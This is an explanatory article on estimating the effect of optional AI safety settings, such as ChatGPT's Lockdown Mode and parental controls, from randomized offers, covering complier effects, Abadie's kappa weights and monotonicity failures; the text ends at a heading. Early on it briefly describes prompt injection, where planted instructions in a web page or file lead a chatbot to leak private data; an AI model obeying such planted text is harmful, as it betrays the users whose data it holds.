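# Estimating the effect of an AI safety setting from a random offer: complier effects, Abadie's kappa weights and failures of monotonicity

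## Randomly offered safety settings and partial uptake

Many AI products have optional safety settings that are off by default. To estimate a setting's effect on its users, a company can prompt a randomly chosen half of them to turn it on. Some will ignore the prompt, and some users who weren't prompted will find the setting and turn it on themselves. Both halves therefore include users with the setting on and users with it off, but in different proportions. Statisticians call this an encouragement design and usually analyze it with instrumental variables, a method that estimates a treatment's effect from a random push toward it. Work from the 1990s showed that, under certain assumptions, this method estimates the average effect on the people whose behavior the push changes.

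### Two optional settings in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, at first for organizations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On June 4 it began extending the mode to personal accounts. The mode defends against prompt injection, an attack in which a third party plants instructions in a web page or file to get the chatbot to leak private data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages when the mode is on. The mode also removes or restricts deep research, agent mode, file downloads, live connections to outside services and images in answers. OpenAI built it for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and considers it unnecessary for most people.

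Whether a user has the mode on can be ambiguous. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* explains how to switch the mode off for a single chat and leave it on for the rest, so a user whose account has the mode on may still hold their riskiest chats without it. In workspaces that an employer manages, an administrator assigns the mode to members, so prompting the members themselves would have little effect.

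ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced on September 29, 2025, require both a parent and a teenager to act. Either can invite the other to link accounts, and the other must accept (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Linking adds content protections to the teenager's account. It also lets the parent set quiet hours, turn off voice, memory or image generation, and receive an alert if OpenAI's reviewers see signs of acute distress. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then notifies the parent. On July 13, 2026, OpenAI widened the alerts to cases such as a ban for violent activity, and let parents make Study Mode, a mode for schoolwork, the default in new chats. This update appears on the German edition of the page, *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025).

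By contrast, OpenAI automatically moves some users to the teen version of the chatbot that followed in August 2026. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, these are users who give an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. Parents who want the controls still have to link accounts.

OpenAI gives no uptake figure for Lockdown Mode or parental controls in these announcements or in the help page, and it describes no trial that offered either to a random share of users. In October 2026 it did say that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. But the Reuters story, published by Geo News as *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), has no matching figure for similar conversations without a reminder, and many chats end within five minutes anyway.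 OpenAI also said that users with access to the teen version sent more education-related messages, but the story doesn't identify the comparison group.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after the launch, to test whether the protections work as advertised. Its testers received no parental alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen newly linked accounts. OpenAI replied, as Geo News reported, that linking and alerts can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have come too early. Either way, tests on dummy accounts examine the feature itself, and learning how real users fare with it requires comparing users.

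### Why users who opt in make a poor comparison

Comparing users who have a setting on with users who have it off can give a biased estimate of its effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways. OpenAI aims Lockdown Mode at people whom attackers are likely to single out, so accounts with the mode on might well suffer more data leaks than other accounts even if it prevents many. With parental controls, the bias may be in the opposite direction. A parent who links accounts may also talk with the teenager about life online, and some of the teenager's good outcomes would then be due to those conversations. A company can adjust for what it records, such as age, subscription plan and hours of use, but this helps only to the extent that those records capture why people opt in. They are unlikely to include a user's private worry about being a target.

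A notation from statistics makes the problem exact. Let D stand for uptake: 1 if the user has the setting on, 0 if not. Each user then has two potential outcomes, Y1 with the setting on and Y0 with it off. The effect of the setting on that user is Y1 − Y0, and nobody ever observes both halves of the subtraction. Girard and Guyonvarch (2023), in *Bridging Methodologies*, trace the idea to the "potential yields" in a 1923 paper by Jerzy Neyman and to Donald Rubin, who from 1974 carried it beyond randomized experiments. Writing E for an average, and a vertical bar for "among users with", the difference in the average outcome Y between users who opted in and users who did not splits into two parts:

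Difference in average Y = E(Y1 − Y0 | D = 1) + selection bias

The first part is the average effect on the users who have the setting on. Selection bias is the gap there would be between the two groups if nobody had the setting, or the average of Y0 among users who opted in minus its average among the rest. If Y counts harm and the setting attracts people at high risk, this gap is positive and can outweigh a real benefit.

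### The offer as an instrument

Selection bias would vanish if the company could assign the setting itself at random, but it can only randomize the offer. Let the instrument Z be 1 for a user who gets the offer and 0 for one who does not. Because Z is random, users with and without the offer are alike on average in everything that precedes it, including risks missing from the logs.

Suppose a company prompts a random half of its users to turn on a "safer mode". The outcome Y is 1 if a user suffers a security incident within a month and 0 otherwise, so averages of Y are incident rates. Uptake also has potential values. D1 is whether a user would turn the mode on if prompted, and D0 is whether the same user would turn it on if not prompted. Users fall into four types according to these two values.

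| | Off if offered (D1 = 0) | On if offered (D1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Off if not offered (D0 = 0) | Never-taker | Complier |
| On if not offered (D0 = 1) | Defier | Always-taker |

A user's type depends on the offer. Someone who ignores a small banner may respond to an email from the security team, and would then be a never-taker in an experiment that used the banner and a complier in one that used the email. Economists often use the same terms for influences that nobody designed. Girard and Guyonvarch use an example in which the instrument is living within ten miles of a college, and a complier is a person who would enroll if she lived that close but not if she lived farther away.

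The experiment yields two simple differences. One is the intention-to-treat effect, or ITT, the difference in average outcome between offered and unoffered users:

ITT = E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0)

The other is the first stage, the same difference in uptake:

First stage = E(D | Z = 1) − E(D | Z = 0)

The ITT is the effect of sending the prompt, which is useful to know if the company plans to send prompts. It is a flawed measure of the setting itself because it depends on how persuasive the prompt was. Even an excellent setting has an ITT near zero if nobody reads the prompt. Dividing the ITT by the first stage corrects for this and gives the Wald ratio, named after the statistician Abraham Wald.

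### The assumptions

The Wald ratio has a clear meaning only if several assumptions hold. The first is that the offer is random, meaning that Z is independent of D1, D0, Y1 and Y0. A company meets this condition if it uses a computer to randomly choose which half of its users get the offer and every user has the same chance of being chosen. If the chance differs between groups, the analyst must account for the groups, and the choice of method can affect the result.

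In 2008, Oregon lacked the money to cover all low-income adults through Medicaid, its public health insurance, so it held a lottery for the right to apply. Winning was a random offer, and coverage was the uptake. In the survey that measured the results, the chance of having won varied with household size and survey wave. Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, recommend estimating the offer's effects on outcomes and on uptake within each group, averaging each over the whole sample, and then dividing the average effect on outcomes by the average effect on uptake. The more common regression methods give extra weight to some groups, such as those where the chance of an offer is closest to even. Among all 23,441 respondents, every method estimated that coverage added about one outpatient visit in six months.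 In a subsample of 58 people from three-person households, the recommended method gave 4.0 visits and the two regressions gave 2.8 and 2.3. All three estimates are imprecise because the subsample is so small, but they differ only because of the weighting.

The exclusion restriction requires that the offer affect the outcome only by changing uptake, which is why Y1 and Y0 are not indexed by Z. A prompt that frightens users into choosing better passwords would violate it.

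The first stage must also differ from zero, because the estimator divides by it. This is the easiest assumption to check, since the company observes uptake in both halves.

Monotonicity is the assumption that there are no defiers, meaning that D1 ≥ D0 for every user. The company cannot check this for individual users because it observes only D1 for those offered the setting and only D0 for the rest. It can sometimes guarantee monotonicity by making the setting unavailable without an offer. D0 is then 0 for everyone, so there can be no defiers or always-takers. Statisticians call this one-sided noncompliance. Before June 2026, personal ChatGPT accounts were in roughly this position because their owners could not yet turn on Lockdown Mode. Making it available to a random half of them first would have produced such an experiment.

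Finally, one user's uptake and outcome must not depend on the offers that other users get. This assumption is called no interference, and the notation already assumes it, because Y1 and Y0 are not indexed by what other users do. It is doubtful wherever users share things. If a colleague's locked-down account keeps a shared document from leaking, users without the mode benefit too. With parental controls, a parent and a teenager decide together, so the family is the natural unit to randomize.

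Słoczyński and colleagues consider exclusion and monotonicity "often plausible" when the instrument is a randomized assignment, but this is a judgment about trials in general. An offer of a safety setting is also a message about danger, which could change behavior in ways that an offer of health insurance would not.

### From the Wald ratio to the complier effect

Economists used instrumental variables long before they used potential outcomes. In their standard linear model, the treatment had the same effect on everyone. In a 1994 paper, Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist worked out what the method estimates when effects vary from person to person. Their result can be proved in a few lines, and it was the main reason they shared in the 2021 Nobel prize in economics.

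By the exclusion restriction, the outcome that the company records depends on uptake alone:

Y = Y0 + D × (Y1 − Y0)

Among offered users, D equals D1. Their average outcome is therefore

E(Y | Z = 1) = E(Y0 + D1 × (Y1 − Y0) | Z = 1) = E(Y0 + D1 × (Y1 − Y0))

The second equality holds because the offer is random: offered users are a fair sample of all users, so the condition Z = 1 can go. The same reasoning for users without the offer, whose uptake is D0, gives

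E(Y | Z = 0) = E(Y0 + D0 × (Y1 − Y0))

Subtracting the second average from the first removes Y0:

ITT = E((D1 − D0) × (Y1 − Y0))

Now the four types come in. D1 − D0 is 1 for a complier, 0 for an always-taker or a never-taker, and −1 for a defier. Users whose uptake the offer leaves alone drop out of the average, whatever the setting does for them. With P for a share of all users,

ITT = P(complier) × E(Y1 − Y0 | complier) − P(defier) × E(Y1 − Y0 | defier)

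Monotonicity makes the share of defiers zero and deletes the last term. For the first stage, random assignment gives E(D1 − D0), which is the share of compliers minus the share of defiers, and so under monotonicity simply the share of compliers. Since that share is not zero, it can divide the ITT:

Wald ratio = ITT / First stage = E(Y1 − Y0 | complier)

This is the complier effect, which economists call the local average treatment effect, or LATE. It is "local" because it averages over compliers only.

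The proof needs monotonicity only because the setting's effect can differ between users. If the effect were the same for every user, Y1 − Y0 would be a constant that factors out of the average in the ITT, and the ratio would equal that constant with or without defiers. When effects differ and some users are defiers, the defiers' term enters the ITT with a minus sign, and the ratio need not be an average effect on any group of users.

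### The safer mode in numbers

Suppose that 20% of users are compliers, 10% are always-takers and 70% are never-takers, with no defiers. The mode lowers the compliers' monthly incident rate from 8% to 5%. Always-takers are at high risk, and 12% of them have an incident each month even with the mode on. Only 4% of never-takers have one without it. With 100,000 users in each half of the experiment, the results for one month are as follows.

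| Type | Users in each half | Incidents, not offered | Incidents, offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 10,000 | 1,200 (mode on) | 1,200 (mode on) |
| Compliers | 20,000 | 1,600 (mode off) | 1,000 (mode on) |
| Never-takers | 70,000 | 2,800 (mode off) | 2,800 (mode off) |
| All users | 100,000 | 5,600 | 5,000 |

The company does not know which users belong to which row, but it can observe uptake and incidents in each half. Uptake is 30% in the offered half and 10% in the other, so the first stage is 20 percentage points. The incident rate is 5.0% in the offered half and 5.6% in the other, so the ITT is −0.6 points. The Wald ratio is −0.6 divided by 0.20, or −3 points, which equals the effect on compliers. The offer led 20,000 more users to turn the mode on and 600 fewer to suffer an incident, and 600 is 3% of 20,000.

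An analyst who ignored the offer and compared users by uptake would reach the opposite conclusion. Across both halves, 40,000 users have the mode on and 3,400 of them suffer an incident, a rate of 8.5%. Of the 160,000 with the mode off, 7,200 do, a rate of 4.5%, so the mode appears to add 4 points to the risk. Restricting the comparison to the offered half does not help much, because the always-takers still have the mode on and the never-takers still have it off. The rates in that half are 7.3% with the mode on and 4% with it off.

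The company can also recover the two incident rates whose difference is the complier effect. In the unoffered half, only always-takers have the mode on, so the company can count their 1,200 incidents directly. In the offered half, the 30,000 users with the mode on have 2,200 incidents. Subtracting the always-takers' 1,200 leaves 1,000 among 20,000 compliers, or 5%. Users with the mode off in the unoffered half have 4,400 incidents, and subtracting the never-takers' 2,800 leaves 1,600 among compliers, or 8%.

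Low uptake makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by a first stage of 0.20 multiplies the statistical uncertainty of the ITT by five. With 100,000 users in each half, the 95% confidence interval around the Wald ratio runs from about −4 to −2 points. With 10,000 in each half, it runs from about −6 to just above zero, so a smaller company with the same mode and prompt could not rule out that the mode has no effect. For a setting that OpenAI recommends to few people, the share of compliers might be well under 20%.

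The figure of −3 points also does not automatically apply to the other 80% of users. Always-takers have the mode on and never-takers have it off whether or not they receive the offer, so the data cannot show what the mode does for either group. According to Girard and Guyonvarch, Angrist and Imbens held that a complier effect may or may not be informative about the average treatment effect in the whole population, and they urged researchers to repeat their estimates in varied settings before extrapolating. How far the safer mode's result might apply to other users depends partly on how compliers differ from them. The company cannot identify individual compliers, because an offered user with the mode on may be a complier or an always-taker, but it can estimate compliers' average traits from the same data using kappa, a set of weights devised by the economist Alberto Abadie.

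## How Abadie's kappa weights work

Let X stand for the traits that a company recorded for each user before the experiment, such as age, subscription plan or past incidents. Let p(X) be the chance that a user with those traits gets the offer. In the safer-mode experiment, p(X) is 1/2 for everyone. Abadie's kappa weight, written κ, depends only on a user's offer, uptake and p(X):

κ = 1 − D(1 − Z) / (1 − p(X)) − (1 − D)Z / p(X)

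If a user's uptake matches the offer (D = Z), both fractions are zero and the weight is 1. Otherwise the weight is negative, equal to −p(X)/(1 − p(X)) for a user who has the mode on without an offer and −(1 − p(X))/p(X) for a user who has it off despite an offer. When p(X) is 1/2, every weight is +1 or −1.

The negative weights isolate compliers as a group without identifying any of them individually. Every complier's uptake matches the offer, but so does the uptake of always-takers who got the offer and never-takers who did not. Under monotonicity, users whose uptake does not match the offer are all always-takers or never-takers. Because the offer is random, they resemble the always-takers and never-takers whose uptake does match, and their negative weights cancel those users out.

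### The theorem and its proof

In 2003 Abadie published a theorem about any quantity g that an analyst can compute from a user's outcome, uptake and traits. Its average over compliers equals a weighted average over everyone:

E(g | complier) = E(κ × g) / E(κ)

Kappa weights require the same assumptions as the Wald ratio, except that the offer needs to be random only among users with the same traits. For each set of traits, some users must get the offer and some must not, and the offer must raise uptake.

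The proof takes the types in turn. Fix a set of traits and write p for p(X). An always-taker has D = 1, so κ is 1 with an offer and −p/(1 − p) without one. The chances of these two cases are p and 1 − p, which makes the average weight

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−p/(1 − p)) = p − p = 0

An always-taker has uptake 1 and outcome Y1 with or without the offer, so g is the same in both cases. The average of κ × g over always-takers is therefore also zero.

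A never-taker has D = 0 and outcome Y0 either way. Here κ is −(1 − p)/p with an offer and 1 without one, and the average is again zero:

p × (−(1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) × 1 = 0

A complier's uptake always matches the offer, so κ is always 1 and κ × g is simply g. Compliers are all that remains, since monotonicity excludes defiers, whose weights would average −1. Hence

E(κ × g | X) = P(complier | X) × E(g | complier, X)

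Averaging over all traits gives E(κ × g) = P(complier) × E(g | complier). Setting g = 1 gives E(κ) = P(complier), and dividing the first equation by the second proves the theorem. The version for a fixed X also lets a company study the compliers on a single subscription plan. The proof treats each user's type as fixed, but *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) reinterprets the weights for people whose uptake is partly random.

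### Companion weights for outcomes

With g = Y, the theorem gives the compliers' average outcome during the experiment, which mixes compliers who had the mode on with compliers who had it off. Two companion weights separate them:

κ1 = D × (Z − p(X)) / (p(X)(1 − p(X)))

κ0 = (1 − D) × (p(X) − Z) / (p(X)(1 − p(X)))

Since κ1 is zero for anyone with the mode off, never-takers drop out. For an always-taker, κ1 is 1/p with an offer and −1/(1 − p) without one, and these average to zero. For a complier it is 1/p with an offer and zero without one. That averages to 1, and the only outcomes it multiplies are outcomes with the mode on. Therefore

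E(Y1 | complier) = E(κ1 × Y) / E(κ1)

By the same reasoning with the roles reversed, weighting by κ0 gives the compliers' average outcome with the mode off. The complier effect is the difference between the two averages. All three weights take simple values in each of the four combinations of offer and uptake.

| Offer and uptake | Types present | κ | κ1 | κ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered, on | Always-takers and compliers | 1 | 1/p | 0 |
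| Offered, off | Never-takers | −(1 − p)/p | 0 | −1/p |
| Not offered, on | Always-takers | −p/(1 − p) | −1/(1 − p) | 0 |
| Not offered, off | Never-takers and compliers | 1 | 0 | 1/(1 − p) |

### The traits of compliers

Suppose the company classed some users as high-risk before the experiment because of earlier attacks on their accounts. The high-risk share is 40% among always-takers, 10% among compliers and 5% among never-takers. The company does not know these three figures and can only count users in the four cells.

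| Offer and uptake | Users | High-risk users | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered, on | 30,000 | 6,000 | +1 |
| Offered, off | 70,000 | 3,500 | −1 |
| Not offered, on | 10,000 | 4,000 | −1 |
| Not offered, off | 90,000 | 5,500 | +1 |
| Weighted total | 40,000 | 4,000 | |

The weights sum to 40,000, the number of compliers in the two halves combined. The weights for high-risk users sum to 4,000, so the estimated share of compliers who are high-risk is 10%, which matches the true share. The 95% confidence interval is about 9.4% to 10.6%. Among offered users with the mode on, 20% are high-risk, because a third of them are always-takers.

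The companion weights recover the compliers' incident rates in the same way, giving 5% with the mode on and 8% with it off. For the first rate, κ1 gives a weight of +2 to each of the 2,200 incidents among offered users with the mode on, and −2 to each of the 1,200 among unoffered users with the mode on. The weighted total is 2,000, which is 5% of 40,000.

Hangartner, Marbach and colleagues (2021), in *Profiling Compliers in Instrumental Variables Designs*, use a formula that gives the same answer when the chance of an offer is constant. It takes the average over all users and subtracts the averages for never-takers and always-takers, each weighted by the group's share of users. It then divides the result by the first stage. In the example, 9.5% of all users are high-risk, and 9.5 − 0.7 × 5 − 0.1 × 40 leaves 2.0. Dividing by the first stage of 0.20 shows that 10% of compliers are high-risk.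 They also derive a standard error for the result, so an analyst can get one without resampling the data thousands of times.

Profiling compliers requires fewer assumptions than estimating the effect. As Hangartner and colleagues point out, the calculation doesn't use the outcome, so it doesn't need the exclusion restriction. A prompt that frightens users into choosing better passwords would bias the estimated effect of the safer mode, but not the profile of compliers. The traits must be recorded before the offer, because the offer could change them.

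Their application used surgeons' tendency to operate as the instrument. Compliers were patients who would have an operation if their surgeon operated often but not if the surgeon operated rarely. These patients were substantially more likely than never-takers to arrive at the hospital with sepsis. Because sepsis affects outcomes after surgery, the authors warn against applying the complier effect to all patients. The safer-mode profile shows no such difference in risk, since compliers are high-risk about as often as users in general. They could still differ in some way that the company never recorded.

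### What the weights add to the Wald ratio

For the average effect in a simple experiment, kappa weighting adds nothing to the Wald ratio. The difference κ1 − κ0 equals (Z − p)/(p(1 − p)), so if p is constant, the average of this difference times Y is the ITT. Dividing the ITT by the share of compliers gives the Wald ratio.

Most economists who use kappa use it to describe compliers' traits. In *Abadie's Kappa and Weighting Estimators of the Local Average Treatment Effect* (2022, final version 2025), Słoczyński, Uysal and Wooldridge searched the American Economic Association's journals from 2019 and 2020. They found four articles that used Abadie's theorem to estimate compliers' average traits and one that used it to estimate compliers' average outcome without treatment. None used it to estimate the complier effect.

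The weights can also be used to estimate the distribution of an outcome, not just its average. If Y is the money a user loses to attacks, g can be 1 for losses above $1,000 and 0 otherwise. Then κ1 and κ0 give the share of compliers with such losses when the mode is on and when it is off. Repeating this for other thresholds traces out both distributions. A company could learn that the mode prevents a few very large losses but not small ones, which it couldn't learn from the average alone.

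Kappa also allows nonlinear models. Incidents are rare, and a straight-line model of their probability can predict values below zero. An analyst may prefer a curve h(D, X) that stays between 0 and 1, such as a logistic or probit curve. Fitting it by ordinary methods would reintroduce the bias that arises because users choose their own uptake. Among compliers, however, uptake equals the offer, so it is random given X. The analyst can find the curve that best fits compliers by minimizing the average of κ × (Y − h(D, X))². If the true relationship has some other shape, the result is still the best approximation of the chosen form.

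Finally, the weights work when offer rates vary with X. If the company prompts 90% of high-risk users and 50% of the rest, about 16% of offered users will be high-risk, against 2% of unoffered users. The plain Wald ratio could then make a useless mode look harmful. Kappa corrects for this by using each user's own chance of an offer. But a high-risk user who has the mode on without an offer gets a weight of −0.9/0.1, or −9, so a handful of such users can dominate the estimate.

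The usual alternative is two-stage least squares, a regression method that first predicts uptake from the offer and then relates outcomes to predicted uptake. Without traits in the model, it reproduces the Wald ratio. With traits, it may not estimate the complier effect. The manual page for *lateffects*, a command in the statistics program Stata, compares the two methods using data on 3,010 American men. The instrument is growing up near a four-year college, and the treatment is having attended some college. Without adjustment for traits, kappa and two-stage least squares both estimate that college raises the logarithm of hourly wages by 1.28. After adjustment for race, region, urban residence and work experience, kappa gives 0.33 and two-stage least squares gives 0.69. Of these two adjusted estimates, only the kappa estimate has a confidence interval that includes zero.

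### Pension eligibility and savings

Abadie applied his weights to 401(k) plans, the tax-favored retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Economists disagreed about whether these plans made people save more or just moved their savings from one account to another. An employee can join only if the employer has a plan, so Abadie treated eligibility as the offer and participation as the uptake. Noncompliance is therefore one-sided, so among families with the same traits, the complier effect is also the average effect on participants.

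His data covered 9,275 households surveyed in 1991. About 39% were eligible, and 70% of those participated. But employers had not assigned eligibility at random. Eligible families had an average income of about $47,300, and the others about $34,100. Without adjustment, the Wald estimate of how much participation raised a family's net financial assets is $26,940. The raw gap between participants and non-participants is almost the same, $26,806, so using eligibility as an instrument without adjusting for its non-random assignment removed none of the bias.

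Abadie therefore estimated each family's chance of being eligible from its income, age and marital status. He used that chance to compute κ, then fitted a regression weighted by κ. The estimated effect was about $10,800, with a standard error of about $2,300. Two-stage least squares gave $9,400, and an ordinary regression without the instrument gave $13,500.

He also examined individual retirement accounts, or IRAs, which have similar tax advantages but are opened by people on their own. If 401(k) plans were replacing other savings, participants should have been less likely to hold an IRA. An ordinary regression found that they were 5.7 percentage points more likely to hold one. A probit curve fitted with κ reduced this to 2.6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Abadie therefore found no sign that people gave up IRAs when they joined a 401(k), but the survey recorded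 only whether people held an IRA, so it could have missed people who kept one and paid less into it.

All of these estimates assume that eligibility was as good as random among families with the same income, age and marital status, an assumption other economists disputed. A company that randomizes its own offers does not need it.

### Normalized and unnormalized weights

In the population, κ, κ1 and κ0 each average to the share of compliers. In a sample, their averages usually differ slightly, so estimators can use different divisors. An unnormalized estimator divides the totals of κ1 × Y and κ0 × Y by the same number. A normalized estimator divides each total by the sum of its own weights, so that each set of rescaled weights sums to one.

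The choice sounds trivial, but it determines whether the estimate depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. Adding a constant c to every outcome changes an unnormalized estimate by

c × (sum of κ1 − sum of κ0) / divisor

and leaves a normalized estimate unchanged. Constants of this kind are common. Economists often analyze the logarithm of wages, and recording wages in cents instead of dollars adds the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, to every outcome.

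Słoczyński and colleagues re-estimated three well-known studies to show how large the damage can be. One used the Vietnam draft lottery to study the effect of military service on 3,027 men. Another used the college data described above, with a fuller set of regional controls. The third estimated how having at least three children affects mothers' work and income. Its instrument was whether the first two children were the same sex, because parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. The ranges in the table cover the normalized and unnormalized versions they tried.

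| Effect | Coding of the outcome | Normalized | Unnormalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military service on log wage | Cents | 0.23 | −0.46 to −0.41 |
| | Dollars | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Some college on log wage | Cents | 0.33 to 0.38 | −0.32 to −0.29 |
| | Dollars | 0.33 to 0.38 | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| Third child on log income | Cents | −0.14 to −0.13 | 0.28 to 0.29 |
| | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | −0.14 to −0.13 | −0.22 to −0.21 |
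| Third child on working for pay | 1 if working, 0 if not | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| | 2 if working, 1 if not | −0.12 | −0.07 |

In the third study, the unnormalized estimates for income are statistically significant in both rows but have opposite signs. In theory the problem disappears as samples grow, but this sample of more than 220,000 women was evidently not large enough. In the military study, switching from dollars to cents changed one estimate by 0.44. Since the constant was 4.6, the sums of κ1 and κ0 must have differed by about a tenth of the divisor.

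The military estimates in the table come from a model in which the chance of draft eligibility changes smoothly with age. When the model instead allowed a separate chance for each age, all the estimators gave 0.24 in either unit. Such a model reproduces the share of men who were eligible at each age, which forces the two sums to be equal. For the same reason, a company with a simple experiment can avoid the problem by setting p to the share of users who actually got the offer. If each user has a one-half chance of getting the offer, that share will be close to one half but rarely exactly that.

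For general use, Słoczyński and colleagues recommend a normalized estimator that Derya Uysal proposed in 2011. It divides the difference in weighted average outcomes between offered and unoffered users by the same difference in uptake. Offered users are weighted by 1/p(X) and unoffered users by 1/(1 − p(X)). Słoczyński and colleagues suggest estimating p(X) by covariate balancing, which chooses the parameters of the model for p(X) so that the weighted groups have equal average traits.

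Their advice to normalize has an exception when noncompliance is one-sided. If nobody can use the mode without an offer, no user has a negative κ1, so the sum of κ1 must be positive. But κ0 is still negative for every offered user who declines, and its sum can be close to zero by chance. An estimator that normalizes κ1 and κ0 separately divides by both sums, so it can fail in this way, while an unnormalized estimator that divides only by the sum of κ1 can't. Uysal's estimator is normalized and also has a positive divisor in this case, which is another reason for the recommendation.

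In simulations with 500 people and almost no always-takers, the estimators that divide by the sum of κ0 were erratic when some people had only a 1% chance of an offer. In a design where the effect did not vary with X, every weighting estimator had a mean squared error at least 31% larger than that of two-stage least squares. When the effect did vary with X, the 95% confidence intervals from two-stage least squares contained the true complier effect at most 66% of the time, and almost never in the largest samples. Uysal's estimator with covariate balancing had the smallest errors when the effect varied with X, even if the model of p(X) was wrong.

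### Doubly robust estimators

Weighting alone relies on a correct p(X). Doubly robust estimators add models that predict outcomes and uptake from traits, and in large samples they reach the complier effect if either p(X) or these other models are correct. The formula in *The finite sample performance of instrumental variable-based estimators* (2022) starts with each user's predicted outcomes with and without the offer, then adds a correction based on the prediction errors, each divided by the chance of the offer status the user actually had. The errors average zero under any weighting if the outcome model is right, and the correction removes that model's mistakes if p(X) is right. Applying the same steps to uptake gives the number by which the outcome result is divided.

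This version can be unstable because its weights do not sum to one. Słoczyński, Uysal and Wooldridge (2022), in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, propose using the weights earlier, when fitting the models:

1. Estimate p(X).
2. Fit models of outcomes and uptake to the offered users, weighting each by 1/p(X), and separate models to the unoffered users, weighting each by 1/(1 − p(X)).
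3. Use these models to predict every user's outcome and uptake with and without the offer.
4. Divide the average difference in predicted outcomes by the average difference in predicted uptake.

On Abadie's 401(k) data, this method gave an estimate that participation added $8,046 to net financial assets, with a standard error of $2,587. The older doubly robust formula gave $5,416 and weighting alone gave $3,994, both with standard errors above $4,000. All three estimates used the same household survey and instrument, but only the new method's estimate was clearly different from zero. It is somewhat reassuring that this estimate agrees with Abadie's, but the spread shows how much the estimated effect can depend on the estimator when the offer is not random.

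A company that randomizes knows p(X), so mistakes in its outcome model cannot bias a doubly robust estimate in large samples. An outcome model that predicts incidents well is still worth including because it reduces noise.

Under one-sided noncompliance, the company can also test whether its records capture why users opt in. It estimates the effect on users who turned the mode on in two ways, first from the random offer and then by comparing them with similar users who have the mode off. The two estimates should agree if the recorded traits account for opting in. Słoczyński and colleagues ran this test on the 401(k) data. For financial assets, they found no significant difference between the estimates (p = 0.46), but the standard errors were above $3,000, so the test could have missed a large difference. For IRA ownership, the effect was 7.0 percentage points when they compared similar people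 and 4.1 when they used the instrument. This difference was statistically significant, so income, age, marital status and family size evidently did not capture everything that distinguishes savers.

A company that records hundreds of traits may want to use machine learning to estimate these models. Singh and Sun (2019), in *De-biased Machine Learning in Instrumental Variable Models for Treatment Effects*, developed a doubly robust way to do this for complier effects, traits and outcome distributions. Their preferred version learns the balancing weights directly, which avoids dividing by an estimated probability that may be close to zero. They also proposed a test of whether two instruments move the same compliers. A company could use it to compare users who respond to a banner with users who respond to an email. A difference in average traits would show that the two groups differ, but groups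 with similar averages could still contain different people.

### Software and low uptake

Stata's `lateffects` command offers normalized kappa, covariate balancing and the newer doubly robust estimator. The manual entry *lateffects postestimation* describes a follow-up command that lists compliers' average traits beside those of the whole sample and can save each person's κ. *drlate* (Uysal, Sloczyński and Wooldridge) presents another Stata command with more estimators. *Doubly robust estimation of the LATE and LATT with drlate* (Venkitasubramanian, 2026) describes a package for the free program R that includes the whole set of estimators and a function for complier profiles.

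None of this software can make up for a prompt that few users follow, because every estimator divides by an estimate of the share of compliers. If a prompt raises uptake from 1% to 1.5%, with 10,000 users in each half, the F statistic, a common measure of first-stage strength, is about 10. Venkitasubramanian's package prints a warning when the statistic is below 10.

Complier profiles are also imprecise, and how imprecise depends heavily on the choice of weight. An analyst can average a trait using κ, κ1 or κ0, and all three give the right answer in large samples. Suppose that 10% of compliers, 40% of always-takers and about 10% of all users are high-risk. The standard error of the estimated share among compliers is then about 17 percentage points with κ1, 42 with κ and 85 with κ0. κ1 is the most precise because it gives zero weight to users with the mode off, who make up almost 99% of the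 sample and are mostly never-takers who contribute only noise. Even 17 points is far too imprecise to be useful. With a million users in each half, the standard error would fall to about 1.7 points with κ1 and 4.2 with κ.

Ordinary confidence intervals for the effect are unreliable in such cases because they assume that the divisor is far from zero. The R package can instead compute a Fieller confidence set, which allows for a divisor near zero. If the first stage is weak, this set may have no upper or lower limit, so the data cannot rule out even very large effects.

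## What goes wrong when an offer turns some users away

An offer that changes few users' choices makes the estimate imprecise, but a company can fix that by enrolling more users. Enrolling more users does not reduce the error that can come from defiers, who would have the setting on without the offer and off with it.

An offer could create defiers in several ways. A user who was about to look for the safer mode might take the prompt for marketing and lose interest. De Chaisemartin (2014) points out in *Tolerating defiance?* that people offered payment to take a treatment may infer that it isn't worth much. Finding out whether safety prompts put users off in practice requires data, but we can calculate how defiers would affect the estimate.

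*Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) introduced monotonicity to rule this problem out. Imbens and Angrist noted that even if the treatment helped everyone, people who received the offer could have the same average outcome as people who didn't, or a worse one. This can happen because the loss to people whom the offer turns away can cancel or exceed the gain to people whom it draws in.

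### The Wald ratio with defiers

The earlier derivation used monotonicity to delete the defiers' term from the ITT and their share from the first stage. Keeping both gives

Wald ratio = [P(complier) × complier effect − P(defier) × defier effect] / [P(complier) − P(defier)]

This is a weighted difference between two effects. To see how far it strays from the complier effect, let λ be the share of defiers divided by the first stage. Then

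Wald ratio = complier effect + λ × (complier effect − defier effect)

The error therefore depends on the share of defiers relative to the first stage, and on how much the setting's effect differs between compliers and defiers. Noack (2021), in *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption*, traces this observation to a 1996 paper by Angrist, Imbens and Rubin.

### The safer mode with defiers

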